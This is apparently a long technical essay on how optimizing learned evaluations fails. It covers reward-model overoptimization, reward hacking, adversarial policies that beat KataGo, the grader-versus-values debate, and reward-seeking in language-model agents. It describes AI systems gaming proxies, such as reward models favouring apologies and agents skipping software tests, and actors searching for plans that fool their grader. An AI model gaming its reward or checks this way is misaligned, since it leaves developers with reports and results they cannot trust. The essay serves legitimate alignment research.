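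The harm depends on novel plans being worse on average, as well as harder to judge. If their average value were the same as that of familiar plans, the best-looking novel plan would be worth about 0.8, which is well below 2.5 but better than a random choice. People have arranged the world to suit themselves, so most drastic departures from normal practice by a capable agent are plausibly bad, but this is an assumption that the statistics do not establish.

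### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its average error on data it was not trained on. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on such a test guarantees low worst-case regret. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which a policy that optimizes the learned reward can still have high regret.

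These results are compatible because the error that counts as sufficiently low depends on the test data. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose there are finitely many situations, each appears in the test data with probability at least p, and the average absolute error is ε. The reward model cannot be wrong by more than ε/p in any one situation, since a larger error would push the average above ε. A policy that maximizes the learned reward can lose at most ε/p per step because the model overrates it, and another ε/p because the model underrates the best policy. So

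regret per step ≤ 2ε/p

If ε is 0.01 and the rarest situation makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, the bound is 200, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 1. If the data omit a situation the agent can reach, p is zero and there is no bound. The guarantee therefore requires test data that cover everything the agent might do, including things nobody wants it to do.

The example with 200 plans illustrates the unfavorable result. If one test plan in 1,000 is novel, the average absolute error is about 0.0024, and making novel plans rarer in the test can make it arbitrarily small. But the agent still chooses the same plan, because its choice depends on which plans it can find.

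Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under policy regularization, which penalizes an agent for departing from the behavior of a reference policy.

### When a proxy is unhackable

A designer might hope to avoid all this with a proxy that is incomplete but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such proxies exist. Writing J(π) for the average total reward of policy π, they call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

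J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, improving the policy according to the proxy can never make it worse according to the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favors cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. This proxy omits only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either room it includes.

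Even this proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day is worth 1 a day to the owner, while tossing a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic is worth 0.5 on average. The proxy scores these plans 0 and 0.5, so it ranks the worse plan higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or gives every policy the same value. The argument is short if the agent may toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout:

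1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best by both rewards, and some policy is worst by both.
2. Any policy π has the same true reward as some mixture that follows the best policy with probability a and the worst otherwise. It has the same proxy reward as a mixture with probability b.
3. If a and b differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them is better than π by one reward and worse by the other, which would make the proxy hackable.
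4. So a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem also covers policies that choose afresh at every step, and it still holds when the set contains only policies within some margin of the best. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, though finding it may require knowing the true reward.

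This definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues some excellent policy that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They still advise developers to treat learned rewards as aids for training a policy in a controlled setting and to validate the policy before deploying it.

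*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The agent with 200 plans meets the *Correlated Proxies* definition. Under a reference policy that picks familiar plans at random, score and value correlate perfectly and the average value is 0, but maximizing the score yields −1.2.

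### Overoptimization of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

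One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The team measured how far each method had moved the distribution of responses from the original one, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

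best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much early optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

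Gao and colleagues also considered the formula for expected true value given the score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, so there was another cause. They expect the decline came mostly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

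Larger proxy models and more data reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the team thought this might depend on their settings. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model.

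These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and the gold model could not show where people's labels differ from what they want. The team also warned that the formulas might fail for a system that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

#### What later work changed

The rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, they found the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the general shape more than the exact formula.

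Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, should add βd ln k to the final score. By that formula, the second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf et al., 2025) found in simulations that overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original language model in each round was the most robust procedure, but it left less room for optimization.

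Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that in a simple model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The data term has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above average. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more optimization than that risks exploiting the proxy's errors, and allowing less wastes information. The cost of improvement is steep, because doubling the gain takes roughly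 the fourth power of the number of relevant comparisons.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, the plain logarithm 99.0% and a straight line 57.1%. The returns to data clearly diminish, but the first two results are too close to show which formula is better. The square root of the logarithm fit better in tests on two larger proxy models with noise-free labels.

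Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome of extreme optimization depends on how common very large errors are. If large errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are more common, so that the distribution has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the original model. The reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

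The favorable result for light-tailed errors holds in the limit, and getting close to that limit can take a very large number of plans. In the example with novel plans, the errors are normal, so the best-looking novel plan would become good if there were enough of them. But the agent would need about four billion novel plans before its choice was worth as much as an average familiar plan.

### Remedies and their costs

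Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which replaces each score with the expected true value given that score. In the example with 200 plans, this lowers the best novel plan's score from 5.9 to −1.2 and leaves the scores of familiar plans unchanged, so the agent chooses correctly. The correction depends on what the agent believes about its own errors. If it thought novel plans were as good as familiar ones on average, and its error on them had a standard deviation of 1, it would lower the score only to 3.0 and still choose the novel plan.

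*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing among charitable projects, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic because people cannot assign precise probabilities to uncertainties they poorly understand. This objection applies at least as strongly to an agent in a situation its designers did not foresee.

A cruder method is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

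adjusted score = s − k × (standard deviation of the error)

With k = 1, the best novel plan's score drops from 5.9 to 2.9, and the agent usually still chooses it. With k = 2, the score drops to about −0.1, and the agent nearly always chooses a familiar plan. The penalty can also make the agent reject good plans. A novel plan with a true value of 4 would be better than almost any familiar plan, but with k = 2 its adjusted score would average −2. The agent also needs an estimate of its error, which a network that outputs a single number does not provide.

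**Ensembles.** One way to get that estimate is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. The agent can use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) propose ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, partly because the more obvious remedy, a larger reward model, is not always feasible when each one starts from a language model that is expensive to pretrain.

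If nine models made independent errors on novel plans, averaging their scores would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 3 to 1. The best-looking novel plan would then score about 1.5, less than the best familiar plan. But if all nine had learned to score apologies highly, they would make the same mistake, and neither averaging nor a disagreement penalty would correct it. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to train the reward models and score each plan.

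Developers can instead limit optimization by stopping training early or capping the KL divergence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe conditions under which fully optimizing a fixed proxy is catastrophic but the right limit on capability gives valuable results. That limit is hard to find without access to the true reward. *PIRA* notes that such constraints often leave some of a model's potential unused. A small, targeted change can also do damage while staying under a cap on average divergence.

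**Sampling from good plans.** A quantilizer, an idea that Skalse and colleagues credit to Taylor (2016) and list among possible alternatives to maximizing reward, draws at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution. This distribution might be, for example, the plans that a competent person would consider. If the agent keeps the top fraction q, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

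P(plan under the quantilizer) ≤ P(plan under the base distribution)/q

The same bound applies to expected harm, no matter how inaccurate the harmful plans' scores are. If sampling from the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices, sampling from its highest-scoring 1% leads to disaster at most once in 10,000.

With the 200 plans as the base distribution, sampling from the top 30% gives a true value of about 0, compared with about −0.35 for the top 10% and −1.2 for always choosing the highest-scoring plan. A better base distribution helps more. If only 1% of its plans were novel, sampling from the top 10% would give about 1.7.

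That is still well below the 2.5 for the best familiar plan among 100. The loss recurs with every decision, even where the evaluation is reliable. The bound on harm also weakens over a long run of choices, because small risks accumulate. Someone also has to supply a base distribution that is already fairly safe, which is hardest for tasks nobody has done before.

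## Whether more thinking corrects a bad evaluation

An agent that can think before it acts does not have to accept its first impression. It can look further ahead, compare alternatives and find that a plan with a high score leads to a bad outcome. Shannon's program does this when its search finds a checkmate that could not be detected by counting the pieces. But more thinking may not be enough. The best Go programs play far better than any person and can examine thousands of positions before each move, yet they lose to a strategy that beginners can learn to defend against.

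### How tree search uses the evaluation

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Its neural network has a policy head and a value head, which do the work of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Monte Carlo tree search combines the two by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit:

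1. The program starts from the position on the board and follows moves down through the tree, choosing one at each position.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the value head scores it.
3. The program includes that score in the average for every move along the path.

After a set number of visits, the program normally plays the move it has visited most. In step 1, programs of this type choose the move a with the highest value of

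Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average score, for the player whose turn it is, of the positions reached through the move. P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of those visits that followed this move, and c controls how much the program explores. The program therefore directs its visits to moves that have scored well and moves to which the policy head gives a high probability.

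KataGo learns by playing against itself. The value head learns to predict the winner, and the policy head learns to imitate the moves that the search selects. A better search therefore produces a better network, which improves the search. The same loop can also preserve a mistake. If the value head misjudges a kind of position that neither side exploits in self-play, the search tends not to explore it, and the policy head learns to give low probability to the moves that lead to it.

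AlphaGo also used fast playouts to the end of the game. KataGo relies on its network instead, so the rules determine a line's result only when the search tree reaches the end of the game.

### The circular groups

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for positions that KataGo misjudges. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass. The attack could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. Its own search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies.

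The team's first adversary made KataGo pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a surrounded area earns no points while enemy stones remain in it, even if a human player would consider those stones lost. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

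Training against the patched program produced a very different attack. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to protect the ring until it is too late. The attack also works without the patch, as these results show:

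| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and it is unclear how much the last tenfold increase in search helped. The overall decline from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

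The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by playing better Go in general. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and letting it search beyond 600 visits per move brought no improvement.

In games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. This estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured KataGo's stones. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

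Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but an opponent this weak should win almost no games. People applied the strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

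### Why ten million visits were not enough

KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately as it searched more. But when the network misjudges a position, the search still relies on that same network to score positions and suggest which moves to explore.

A very large search can still neglect a short sequence of moves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the adversary needs three precise moves before the capture becomes obvious, and the policy head gives each a probability of 1%. While the value head rates these moves the same as their alternatives, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If KataGo's own replies are predictable, about one visit in a million follows all three moves. A search of 4,096 visits will almost certainly miss the capture, while a search of 10 million will reach it about ten times. Once it does, the score changes and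 the search gives that line more visits, though by then it may be too late to save the ring. If the probabilities were 0.1% instead, only one visit in a billion would follow the line, and even a search of 10 million visits would probably miss it.

Averaging many scores does not remove an error that they share. If each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ, then the average of N scores has an error with variance

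σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

When the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 scores reduces the typical error to a hundredth of its original size. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, averaging 10 million scores reduces it by only about 5%. Most of the positions that KataGo examines before the capture contain the same ring, so its errors on them are probably strongly correlated.

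The passing mistake should be easier for search to correct. If KataGo passes and its opponent passes too, the game ends and the rules determine the result, so the value head isn't needed. The search only has to look ahead to the opponent's next move. To correct its evaluation of a ring, KataGo has to search until the capture is close enough to affect the score.

### Attempts to repair the evaluation

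More training might correct an evaluation that search cannot. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a later version that searched only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of its games against that same later version at 4,096 visits per move.

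In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this defense with more training, along with two other defenses. The first of these alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The second used a different type of neural network. The team then trained new attackers against each defended program.

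| Defense | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on circular positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on circular positions, to December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on circular positions, to May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Circular group, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
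| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Circular group, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo sacrifices two stones expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The mistake is strange because the network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. Even without the rule, the exchange would not have helped KataGo.

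The nine rounds gave some protection, and the final program beat all the earlier attackers. Extra thinking helped against the separate attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched 4,096 visits instead of 512. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games at a much higher level of search. Training that attacker took about a quarter of the computation used for the program it beat.

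Most of the successful attacks used circular groups that varied in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People see these as minor differences that hardly change how to defend. The networks learned to handle particular examples without learning the general danger. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and suggest that training against enough attacks might eventually make a program robust. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenses.

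#### The developer's explanation

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from the program's convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points and passes it outward layer by layer. Such a network might learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group is safe, which might fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it played at the level of the top human players with 32,768 visits per move. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker, and it misjudged circular groups on boards as small as 11 × 11.

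The result shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. Both types of network may still have learned a similar local procedure, since a transformer can relate distant points but may not have learned to do so correctly. The team suspects that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. They also cite a hybrid of the two network types that another team built in 2024. It handled a set of circular positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

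#### A failure of capability

KataGo's mistake is arguably a capability failure, because the program still aims to win. It does not seek rings for their own sake, and its estimate falls once its search finds the capture. More search brings its play closer to what its designers wanted, whereas an agent with the wrong goal could use extra search to pursue that goal more effectively. The mistake also counts as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because KataGo could not reliably save its ring.

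When KataGo's search reaches the end of the game, the actual result replaces the value head's estimate, and KataGo chooses its move accordingly. By the behavioral test for whether a score is an estimate or a goal, the value head's score is therefore an estimate rather than KataGo's goal, although a high score normally agrees with winning. The Go experiments show that search can fail to correct a mistaken estimate, but they do not show a program deliberately choosing a high score over a win.

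### Agents that reflect on their evaluation

KataGo cannot consider whether its value head is reliable for circular groups and adjust its search accordingly. A more general agent might be able to do this. Turner, who argued that reward is not usually an agent's goal, also argued in 2022 that such an agent would avoid the worst errors in its own evaluation, as long as a high evaluation was not its goal.

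His target is a design in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. For example, the designers may want diamonds, so they build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce and an actor that tries to get the highest grade. Turner's argument has six steps:

1. The number of possible plans is so large that any realistic grader will give some bad plans very high grades.
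2. An actor that wants high grades has a reason to look for those plans, because a plan that fools the grader serves its goal as well as an honest plan with the same grade.
3. A more capable actor is better at finding them, so the grader has to be reliable for every plan the actor can devise.
4. An agent can also use evaluations without making high evaluations its goal. What it values then guides its thinking, including its choice of what to think about next.
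5. If this agent values diamonds, it can predict that searching for plans that fool its evaluation will produce fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to search for them.
6. Its values therefore do not have to give the right answer for every imaginable plan. They have to work in the situations that the agent actually enters, and the agent helps to choose those situations.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He objects to making the grade itself the purpose of planning, but not to graders in general. Designers can use one to provide rewards during training, and an agent can think of a few plans and choose the one that seems best.

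He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. If he is clever enough, he will look for ways to impress her without working. In the other version, he wants to work hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he will daydream about it during mathematics, so he finds an excuse to leave. He uses his knowledge of his own weakness to keep it from defeating his purpose.

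#### What the agent must know about its errors

The earlier example with 200 plans shows how this might work. An agent that knows how unreliable its scores for novel plans are can leave those plans out without first correcting each score. It then gets about 2.5, instead of choosing the novel plan that scored 5.9 but was worth −1.2.

But the agent must get that knowledge from somewhere other than the scores. If it uses the scores to predict what a wider search will achieve, it will expect 5.9 and search more widely. Step 5 of Turner's argument therefore requires the agent to have a fairly good understanding of where its evaluation will fail, though the evaluation itself can be imperfect.

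Turner accepts that some errors of evaluation will remain. For example, a person choosing between three research projects may reject the best one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it. This error is much smaller than one found by searching every possible plan for the highest score. He also accepts that an agent with good values could come to harm if something else were choosing its observations in order to defeat it. KataGo faces a similar problem when the adversary leads it into positions that fool its value head, even though KataGo does not search for those positions itself.

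#### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with values that were already correct. Whatever the design, a capable agent's plans result from strong selection, which may favor something slightly different from what the designers intended. Shah imagined a boy with almost the right values, who wanted challenging work instead of a good education. He might take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. He would not want to fool his mother or himself, but she would still not get what she wanted.

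A similar mistake could occur when training an agent to make diamonds. If the trainers sometimes reward it for pictures that they mistake for diamonds, the agent may learn to value those pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later produce large amounts of clear quartz. Shah also doubted that considering only two or three plans would make the agent safe, because some process must already have selected those plans. Restricting the agent to plans that resemble ones people have tried would help for a while, but people will eventually want it to do new things.

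Turner answered that many imperfections in an agent's values are harmless. Two people can value slightly different things about school and both become good students. Likewise, an agent that loses one of its habits for getting diamonds may still produce many diamonds in other ways. He added that designers who use a grader also face the problem of training, since they must produce both a good grader and an actor that pursues its grades. Even if they succeed completely, the actor pursues grades, whereas an agent successfully trained to have the right values pursues diamonds.

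Shah replied that a grader does not need to be perfect either, only good enough that the particular agent cannot exploit its mistakes. He also distinguished a missing habit from a wrong goal. An agent that occasionally overlooks a way to make diamonds will still make them, but an agent that values pictures of diamonds will use all its planning ability to make pictures.

Turner and Shah were partly answering different questions. Turner was arguing about what an agent will do once it has a certain kind of motivation, and Shah about whether designers can produce that motivation. Turner gives a good reason not to build an agent whose only goal is a high grade. Shah's examples show that an agent without that goal can still pursue the wrong proxy. The cleaning robot whose goal is a clear floor can reflect carefully, guard against every error about whether the floor is clear, and still push the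 trash under the sofa.

#### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes thought Turner's criticism applied mainly to simple graders that never change and must judge an enormous range of plans. A grader could learn from its mistakes and give low scores to plans that seem suspicious, regardless of their predicted results. It could also compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, so that losing a few would do little harm. Agents with graders could therefore be robust to small faults, as agents without them can be.

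Byrnes also argued that Turner's design moves the conflict to one between the programmer and the agent, which learns a different idea of what counts as a diamond. When the agent finds something that meets only its own definition, it sees a clever way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees an exploited loophole. Looking only at the agent hides this disagreement, because its thoughts and values are consistent with each other.

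Turner attributed much of this disagreement to unclear writing. He later specified that he meant systems in which the grader's output is the main or only thing that the actor optimizes. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as the most fun fits this description, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun does not. This clarification answers the complaint that he rejected all graders, but not the point that the programmer and the agent have different ideas of a diamond.

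#### Reflection in an unfamiliar situation

Another commenter asked what would happen to the hardworking boy if a pandemic closed his school and he went to live on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. Most of his good habits depended on the classroom. He would have no lessons to arrive at on time, and he could put off watching recorded lectures indefinitely. To keep working, he would have to realize that the purpose of his habits had been hard work, make hard work an explicit goal, and plan for the new distractions.

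This would make him more adaptable, but the commenter warned that it would also bring back the danger Turner hoped to avoid. An agent that summarizes its habits as a single goal can summarize them wrongly, then pursue that goal in situations where the habits would have restrained it. For example, a kind person might reduce their moral feelings to one principle and do something extreme because of it. A defender of Turner's view replied that the habits would still influence whether the person adopted such a principle, and that few people who think about ethics abandon their earlier values.

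The exchange produced no experiment that could settle the matter, and Turner called his account of the boy's thoughts speculative. But the exchange shows that an agent can, by reflecting, extend either good values or a mistaken interpretation of them to a new situation. In both cases, the agent uses its existing values to choose which interpretation to accept, unless something outside those values can show that the interpretation is wrong.

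### Emotions and the taste for sugar

People combine fast evaluation with deliberation, and they often cope well with situations their ancestors never met. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that emotions, which he compared to a value function, help explain this.

Sutskever recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to mean that reasoning was not enough to make him an effective agent. He also suggested that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are fairly simple. Much of our emotional system evolved in our mammal ancestors, yet it still helps people in modern cities.

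The case supports the view that deliberation needs some form of fast evaluation, though it involves only one patient, whose injury may have affected more than his emotions. The link between simplicity and robustness is less certain. "Go right" was a simpler rule than "get the coin", but it failed as soon as the coin moved. A simple evaluation is robust only if it depends on something that stays relevant when the situation changes. Fear of injury meets this condition in most places a person might go. However, people have built much of the modern world to suit their own feelings, so it tests those feelings less severely than an environment that developed without regard to them would.

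Sutskever himself gave hunger as an exception, since it guides people badly when food is abundant. The taste for sugar is an example. For most of human evolution, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit and other sources of energy, which were often scarce. Today, shops sell cheap sweet food all year. It still tastes good even when eating more will harm a person's health, and learning about nutrition does not make it taste worse.

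Deliberation can still change what people eat. Someone can read the label, follow a doctor's advice or decide not to keep biscuits in the house. Not buying biscuits is like the schoolboy's decision to walk away from his friends, since both people predict how a temptation will affect them and avoid it. Deliberation helps here because the person also wants to be healthy and can measure health without relying on taste.

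People can also use deliberation to satisfy a taste for sweetness rather than correct it. Confectioners use chemistry and market research to make sweet food more appealing, and other manufacturers sell sweeteners that provide the taste with little or no energy. These sweeteners defeat the purpose for which the taste evolved, but they may serve the goal of a person who wants to enjoy dessert and lose weight.

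The comparison with AI is limited because designers can retrain an agent when they discover a mistake, whereas evolution cannot promptly adjust a person's sense of taste in response to their diet. Until designers discover the mistake, though, the agent may resemble a person who likes sugar and has never heard that too much of it is harmful.

### Access to the goal from outside the evaluation

More thinking can correct a bad evaluation if the agent has information about the goal that does not depend on that evaluation. In chess, the rules provide this information once search reaches checkmate. For a person with a taste for sugar, a medical test can provide it. The information must cover the situation in question and influence the choice.

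The check can come from a judge that is worse overall. An amateur could not beat KataGo in an ordinary game but could learn to see that a ring of stones was in danger. The amateur's judgment would be useful because the amateur and KataGo make different mistakes. Suppose a fast evaluation and a second check each wrongly approve 10% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad plans pass both. If the second check just repeats the first evaluation, 10% still pass, however long the agent spends on it.

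Even an independent check is weaker against an agent that is trying to pass it. In this example, about ten of 1,000 bad plans would pass both tests. An agent pursuing the intended result can abandon a plan that fails a test, but one trying only to pass can keep generating plans until it finds one of the ten.

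## Evidence from language-model agents

KataGo's value head outputs a number that researchers can inspect at every position, but an agent built on a language model usually has no equivalent. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a surrounding program, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded responses more likely. This reinforcement learning may use a critic, but the agent normally runs without one.

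### Where the evaluation might be

The closest thing to a fast evaluation in a language-model agent is a learned tendency to favor steps like those rewarded in training. This is an inference from how developers train the models. The evidence for it comes mostly from what models do and write, not from inspecting a score inside the network.

A standard calculation gives the inference some support. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy then gives response y the probability

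π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses a and b, rearranging gives

r(a) − r(b) = β × ln( [π(a)/π(b)] / [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] )

If training multiplies the probability of response a relative to response b by 20, the implied difference in reward is about 3β. An observer could therefore recover a score from the probabilities of a perfectly trained model. But real training stops short of this optimum, and the model does not necessarily use a score that an observer can calculate. The formula also applies to whole responses, while an agent may take thousands of steps.

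When an agent takes a shortcut that scores well, a learned disposition is only one possible cause:

- The agent may reason about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and do whatever it believes the grader rewards.
- It may have misunderstood the task, or the limits on how to do it.
- It may be continuing a pattern from the text it learned to predict, which no reward ever favored.

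*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for the first of these and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can reward hack through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without thinking about reward. If it came to believe that the grader penalized skipped tests, a model acting purely from habit would keep skipping them, but a reward-seeking model would stop.

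### Comfort in place of advice

A single reply to a worried user is the simplest case because the model takes no actions. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied replies that offer comfort instead of the help the user asked for. In one example, a user has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear and tells the user to file for unemployment that day. A failing reply suggests taking time to process the news and reaching out to friends, and omits or buries the practical steps.

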